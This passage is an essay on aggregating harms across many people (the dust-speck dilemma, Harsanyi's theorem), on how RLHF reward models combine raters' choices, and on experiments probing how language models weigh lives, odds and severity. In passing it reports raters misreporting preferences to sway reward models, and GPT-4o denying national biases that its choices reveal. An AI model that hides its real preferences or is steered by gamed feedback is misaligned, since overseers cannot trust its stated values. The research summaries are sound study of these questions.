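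The majority fares worse if the fanatics want something more terrible. If the outcome they want is worth -10,000 to the majority, the expected value of the draw is -99.01, and the majority should accept a certain outcome of -99, almost as bad as the hell in the first example. In Cederborg's version, the "lesser punishment" that everyone votes for involves tormenting 10^15 minds for each heretic. This is much like Pascal's mugging, except that the threat is real and the fanatics have a vote. A bound on utility would help here too. If no outcome could count as worse than -50, the draw would be worth 0.49 to the majority, and the fanatics could extract only about half of the future's value.

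Replacing the random draw would avoid this problem, but in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that the obvious replacements fail in other ways. If a majority can always win, a 51% majority that would find it mildly pleasant to hurt the other 49% will get its way. If the AI may only take actions that leave nobody worse off, it has no permissible option, because among billions of people every action, including inaction, makes things worse for someone.

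A third option is to add up everyone's utilities after rescaling them to have the same variance. Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and regards all the others as equally worthless. Rescaling stretches the gap between Bob's favourite and the rest to about the square root of the number of options. An ordinary person, who likes about half the options and dislikes the other half, has a gap of only 2 between the two halves. With more than about 2.6 × 10^20 options, Bob outvotes eight billion such people. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this, so the counterexample is an objection to one way of comparing utilities, not to adding them up.

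Cederborg suggests ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This would keep the fanatics' hostile preferences from counting. But it seems to do little for the victim in the speck dilemma, because people who want to avoid a speck have a preference about their own eyes, not about the victim.

### The gamble argument and Harsanyi's theorem

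In the original 2007 discussion, one commenter described the choice as each of the 3^^^3 people would face it, between a certain speck and a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture. Another commenter argued that nearly everyone should take the chance, because most people would blink to keep a speck out of their eye, even though blinking probably adds more than a 1 in 3^^^3 chance that a sadist will capture and torture them. If all N people prefer a 1/N chance of torture to a certain speck, a lottery that tortures one of them at random has unanimous support.

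The economist John Harsanyi turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out its two main assumptions. The first is that each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility theory. The second, called ex-ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, these assumptions imply that the overall good is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If it also makes no difference who is at which level of well-being, the weights are equal.

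The proof is illustrated with two people and some fruit, but its main step works just as well with specks. In one lottery for N people, there is a 1/N chance that everyone gets a speck, and otherwise nobody does. In a second lottery, one person chosen at random gets a speck. Each person's own risk is 1/N in both, so ex-ante Pareto makes the lotteries equally bad. The first is 1/N times as bad as N specks, and the second is as bad as one speck. N specks are therefore exactly N times as bad as one, so the total badness cannot level off as specks are added.

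The same reasoning rules out a cap on total utility, which was the most promising defence against Pascal's mugging. Take the exponential formula with a cap of B units and a population of N = 10B people, where each speck counts as 1 unit. The agent prefers a 5/N chance of specks for everyone, which scores about -0.5, to a speck for one random person, which scores about -1, even though its choice makes each person five times as likely to get a speck. For populations far smaller than B, the formula is nearly linear and the conflict is negligible. But a designer who sets a firm cap can't also guarantee that the agent will respect unanimous preferences in every case.

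*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post applying the theorem to AI, concludes that any other way of combining preferences risks a choice that everyone opposes, so people had "better learn to like" a weighted sum. A commenter answered that people who dislike the theorem's conclusion should ask which assumption to reject, and several assumptions are open to doubt. Elif's theory, for instance, rejects expected utility theory, because it gives a higher level of pain priority however unlikely that pain is. Someone who thinks a speck does no harm can accept the whole theorem, since 3^^^3 times zero is zero, but would then have no reason to blink when a speck got in their eye.

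Fairness is also hard to build into an AI's values. In another commenter's example, one agent wants to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn 90% of it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin flip would give each a 50% chance, while an AI built to make one agent's product would leave the other with nothing. But an agent that follows expected utility theory can never rank a coin flip above both of its possible results. The agents could flip the coin before building the AI, but then the fairness would be in the procedure and not in the AI's values.

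The reply most relevant to the dilemma is that the person tortured still has a complaint. Everyone prefers the lottery before the draw, but afterwards one person would much rather have had the speck, and the organisers knew from the start that there would be such a person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers who accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. In Yudkowsky's dilemma the outcomes are certain, and the victim never agreed to a lottery. The argument for the lottery extends to the dilemma only if we add that it makes no difference who suffers. Then, if the lottery is better than the specks and all its results are equally bad, each result must be better than the specks.

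This complaint has some force, but it applies to much more than torture. It could be made on behalf of anyone who dies in a road accident, against a policy of letting people drive, even if everybody gladly accepted the risk. Those who think the complaint is decisive must either forbid many ordinary risks or explain why torture is different, and the natural explanation is again its severity.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities are not amounts of well-being, because they come from people's choices between gambles. A person who dislikes risk may have a utility equal to, say, the square root of well-being. Two people with well-being of 5 then have a total utility of 4.47, while one at 10 and one at 0 total only 3.16, so the sum favours the worse off. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) replies that if one starts with a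 utilitarian ranking of riskless options, anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum. This dispute hardly matters for the specks, because extra priority for the worst off might raise the torture from 10^15 units to 10^30, and 3^^^3 specks would still outweigh it.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences by a much cruder method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^-(a - b)), where a and b are the two scores.

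Suppose 1,000 raters compare A with B. A is better by 1 unit for each of 990 raters, but it seriously harms the other 10, who are each worse off by 1,000 units. In total, A is worse by 9,010 units. The reward model is trained only on which answer each rater chose, and 99% chose A, so it scores A higher by ln 99, or about 4.6. The data would be identical if the harm were a million units each. The formula treats a large majority as a sign of a large difference in quality, which makes sense if raters share the same values and sometimes make mistakes, but not if they disagree because the answers affect them differently.

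If raters considered only themselves, this method would choose torture for one person over specks for just two others. Real raters often care about other people, and most would presumably reject an answer if they could see that it would get someone tortured. The danger is greater when raters can't see the harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imagined college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

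With more than two answers, the result is no longer a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model with unlimited data and flexibility ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. If 600 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 400 rank them B, C, A, the model ranks B first, even though most raters prefer A.

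| Answer | Average share preferring it to each of the others | Head-to-head majorities won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 |
| B | 70% | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

B wins on the Borda count, although most raters prefer A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda rule favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that divide people. This gives the 400 who rank A last some protection. But before training, many developers replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairs each answer wins, so A comes first.

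The protection is also fragile. Without C in the comparison, A wins by 60% to 40%. C could be just a clumsy paraphrase of B, and Halpern and colleagues warn that sampling near-duplicates of an answer can change the learned scores in this way. The 600 could also make A win by falsely claiming to rank the answers A, C, B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

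Further training can magnify such errors. In the standard formulation, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(βd), where d is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of training. In the two-answer example, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer will favour the harmful one by 99 to 1 when β is 1, and by 9,801 to 1 when β is 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In a test on data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict. Penalising answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method could flag the answer that 10 of the 1,000 raters opposed, but it would not show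 whether those raters found the answer annoying or ruinous. Halpern and colleagues also cover Nash learning, which does without scores and seeks a policy that does well in direct comparisons. With only two answers, it would still choose the one that 990 raters prefer.

To get the missing information, developers have to ask different questions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that the theory of voting should guide which people developers ask, what kind of feedback they collect and how they combine it. Developers could ask for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on utilities recovers the average, which would count the 10 raters' losses in full. But raters could exaggerate, and one person's 1,000 may not mean the same as another's.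 Developers could also ask raters to choose between gambles, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes people can. If a rater would accept a certain but slight disadvantage to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious harm, that choice reveals something about how bad the harm is.

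## Experiments on how language models weigh numbers, severity and odds

A language model gets any preferences it has from training, including training on comparisons like those just described, rather than from a utility function that someone wrote. Researchers can still give a model many choices and see which rule for adding up harms its answers resemble.

### Lives against lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, which treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². It predicts that outcome x beats outcome y with probability Φ((μx - μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.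 For example, x wins 84% of the time when the gap between the means equals √(σx² + σy²).

The larger models' answers were surprisingly consistent, with circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how models treat numbers by offering them outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as N lives in a particular country. The curve U = a ln(N) + b often fitted the results very well. Comparing the curves for OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an exchange rate of roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

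An agent that followed this logarithmic curve would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin flip between saving one person and saving 10,000, though the coin flip saves about 5,000 on average. It would still choose torture over 3^^^3 specks. But a curve fitted to ordinary numbers provides almost no evidence about choices involving 3^^^3, because a curve that levels off much later could fit the same data.

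The shape of the curve might also come from noise. Suppose a model valued all lives equally but estimated numbers with errors proportional to their size. It would confuse 1,000 with 1,100 about as often as 10 with 11, and a logarithmic curve would fit its choices well. Choices between gambles on numbers of lives could distinguish the two explanations.

The exchange rates are more fragile than the curves. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, a gap of only 2.3a between them gives a rate of 10 to 1, and half that gap gives about 3 to 1.

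### How far the exchange rates hold up

One problem is that the question asks what an observation implies about the world, and a model may draw different conclusions from the same news about two countries. When a critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the original researchers replied that letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

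Forcing a model to choose can also turn a slight leaning into a ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a ranking of countries appeared when the experimenters removed the neutral midpoint from a five-point scale, which left no way to rate all lives as equal. Forced choice doesn't fully explain a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, though, since a model with only a slight leaning should still save nine Americans rather than one Japanese person.

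Models' answers also change with the task in which the question is set. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. However, for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The monetary value of a human life nearly doubled between contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, but for none when it had no task.

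Ratios like these become unstable when a utility is close to zero, which probably explains some of the largest shifts but not the median shift. So there is fairly good evidence that models consistently rank saving a life above receiving money, but much less that any model trades one group's lives for another's at a fixed rate.

### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game tests how an agent responds to small chances of large gains, a less extreme version of the problem in Pascal's mugging. A player pays a fee, and someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is 2^n dollars, so each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payoff. With infinitely many possible endings, the expected payoff is infinite.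 Yet people tend to offer only a small sum to play.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness in the answers, 26 models gave finite bids with a median of $10, which looks like human caution.

Huang and colleagues then cut the game off at 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars (about $1 million) if heads never came. The 20 endings with heads and the final prize each add $1 to the expected payoff, for a total of $21. They classed 26 models as "computationally rational" in this version. Most of these bid $21, though the category also includes infinite and unaffordable bids.

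The uncut game is at least as good as the cut one, because both pay the same if heads comes within 20 tosses and otherwise the uncut game pays at least twice as much. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore bid at least as much for the uncut game. Yet the figures imply that at least eleven models bid $10 or less for the uncut game and more than $10 for the cut one. No attitude to risk justifies these bids, as a comparison with three simple rules shows.

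| Rule | Value of the uncut game | Value of the cut game |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | Infinite | $21 |
| Logarithmic utility, with no other money | About $4 | About $4 |
| Ignore any ending less likely than 1 in 1,000 | $9 | $9 |
| Most models in the study | Low and finite (median $10) | $21 |

With a logarithmic utility, the values of the two games differ by less than a thousandth of a cent. A threshold rule for probabilities gives a value close to the models' median bid for the uncut game, but it values the cut game the same. Most likely, the models have learned what people usually say about a famous puzzle, and do the arithmetic when the game has an obvious finite answer. Huang and colleagues mention learned conventions as one possibility, but their experiment can't identify the cause. Even when they made the models calculate the expected payoff first, 23 of the 28 still gave finite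 bids for the uncut game.

Another version gave the models $10,000 and 100 plays, so they could afford at most $100 a play. At the same temperature, Huang and colleagues classed 13 models as following that limit instead of bidding below it. A player who pays $100 every time has less than a 3% chance of winning back the $10,000. Many of these models therefore lack the built-in resistance to long shots that a designer might infer from the $10 bids alone.

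### Ordinary gambles

Models also differ from one another. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They varied the order of the options, presented them as gains or losses, and either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs.

The models fell into two groups. Among the leading commercial and open models, those trained to reason step by step chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 when the probabilities were stated or listed. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their answers changed with the order and wording of the options. Neither group closely resembled people, whose correlation with that agent was only 0.14. Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff, so the human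 correlation would probably be higher for a random set.

Training in mathematics seems to explain much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The conversational version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the other conversational models, while its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models. If this pattern carried over from dollars to lives, developers who trained models to be better at mathematics would also push them towards linear aggregation, without anyone deciding that they should add up harms that way. However, three pairs of money gambles are weak evidence for how models would weigh lives.

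Reasoning reduces inconsistency but does not remove it. In an experiment with 25,920 queries, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between gambles offering a likely small prize or an unlikely large one, and also set a selling price for each gamble separately. They often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists found in people in the 1970s. Choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was plainly better, so the inconsistency came from weighing odds against prize size.

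An agent whose prices conflict with its choices could lose money, like someone with circular preferences. Suppose it prices a risky gamble at $9 and a safe one at $7, but prefers the safe one when offered both. If it will buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell it the risky gamble for $9, swap that for the safe one, and buy the safe one back for $7, leaving the agent $2 poorer with no gamble. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) raises the same concern about software that asks a model to turn a person's stated wishes into numbers. It tests whether a single stable utility in dollars can reproduce the model's judgements, and finds that it cannot.

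These results make it hard to name one rule that models follow. Their choices look logarithmic when the options are numbers of lives, and linear when a reasoning model compares stated payoffs. In the untruncated St. Petersburg game, their choices look neither logarithmic nor linear.

### Harming one person to help many

Money gambles leave out the moral conflict in the dust-speck dilemma. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It adapts a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's utilitarian attitudes, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements concern impartial beneficence, which means helping whoever benefits most, even if the helper ends up worse off. Others concern instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

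Of the 15 models tested, all now old, 11 answered consistently about instrumental harm, and nine of those accepted it significantly less than a sample of ordinary people did. Llama 3 70B averaged 2.02, compared with 3.31 for people. Most models endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than people did, but some of the larger ones did not. Claude 3 Opus averaged 3.13 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.15, compared with 3.65 for people.

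The two attitudes tend toward opposite answers to the dilemma. Someone who rejects instrumental harm would be reluctant to torture one person for the benefit of others, while someone who counts everyone's good impartially has a reason to care about 3^^^3 specks. The questionnaire can't show which attitude would prevail, because its questions don't vary the number of people or the severity of the harm step by step. They also compare deaths with deaths, and even most people who prefer the specks to the torture would add up the harms in that case.

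Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether small changes to a dilemma alter a model's decision. They took 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule and added a line that spelled out the benefits of doing so, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

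In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, spelling out the benefits had the smallest effect, at 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 12.2 for a relative. Models and people therefore respond most strongly to different things. This does not show that models overreact to consequences, since an increase of about 8 points is within the usual range for models too. Sauter and Schirmer could raise or lower the effect in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by adding a direction to its internal activations. Developers may therefore be able to adjust how much weight a model gives to stated benefits, though this result does not establish what the weight should be.

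None of these experiments tests models or people on the dust-speck dilemma. A useful test would compare a severe harm to one person with a mild harm to a thousand people, then a million, then a trillion, and repeat this for several levels of severity. Someone following a linear rule would switch to choosing the severe harm once enough people faced the mild one, and the number required would rise in proportion to the gap in severity. Someone following a threshold rule would never switch. The test should avoid torture and specks, because a model may repeat what it has read about them, as it seems to do with the St. Petersburg game.

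### From answers to actions

A model's choice between two sentences may not predict what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, with fitted utilities predicting 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Other models judged the results without knowing what was at stake.

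Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. A model that cared about the outcomes it ranked highly should have done better work for them. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with no stakes. The models could do better, because urging them to try hard produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time. They also did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, so they were not ignoring the stakes altogether.

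However, when Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a ranking may guide a model's choices between outcomes without affecting how hard it works. For an agent that allocates medicine or electricity, the choices would matter more than the effort.

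Such an agent would also face conditions that these experiments leave out. It would have to estimate the probabilities itself, its small harms would accumulate over many decisions, and it could gather more information before acting. Prompted choices are good evidence of contradictions, such as paying more for the worse of two games, but much weaker evidence that a model which answers sensibly would also choose sensibly with real power.

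Developers supplement learned preferences with explicit rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping to create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should not weigh these constraints against other considerations, and should hold to them even if it meets an argument for crossing one that it can't immediately refute, much as a person might dismiss Pascal's mugger without having a rebuttal. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise name severe harms that its models should never facilitate.

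Anthropic's hard constraints limit what Claude does and do not require it to prevent the harms they cover everywhere, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. This avoids the problem with Asimov's First Law, which also forbids allowing harm through inaction. Outside the hard constraints, the constitution asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it affects, but gives no formula for combining these factors.
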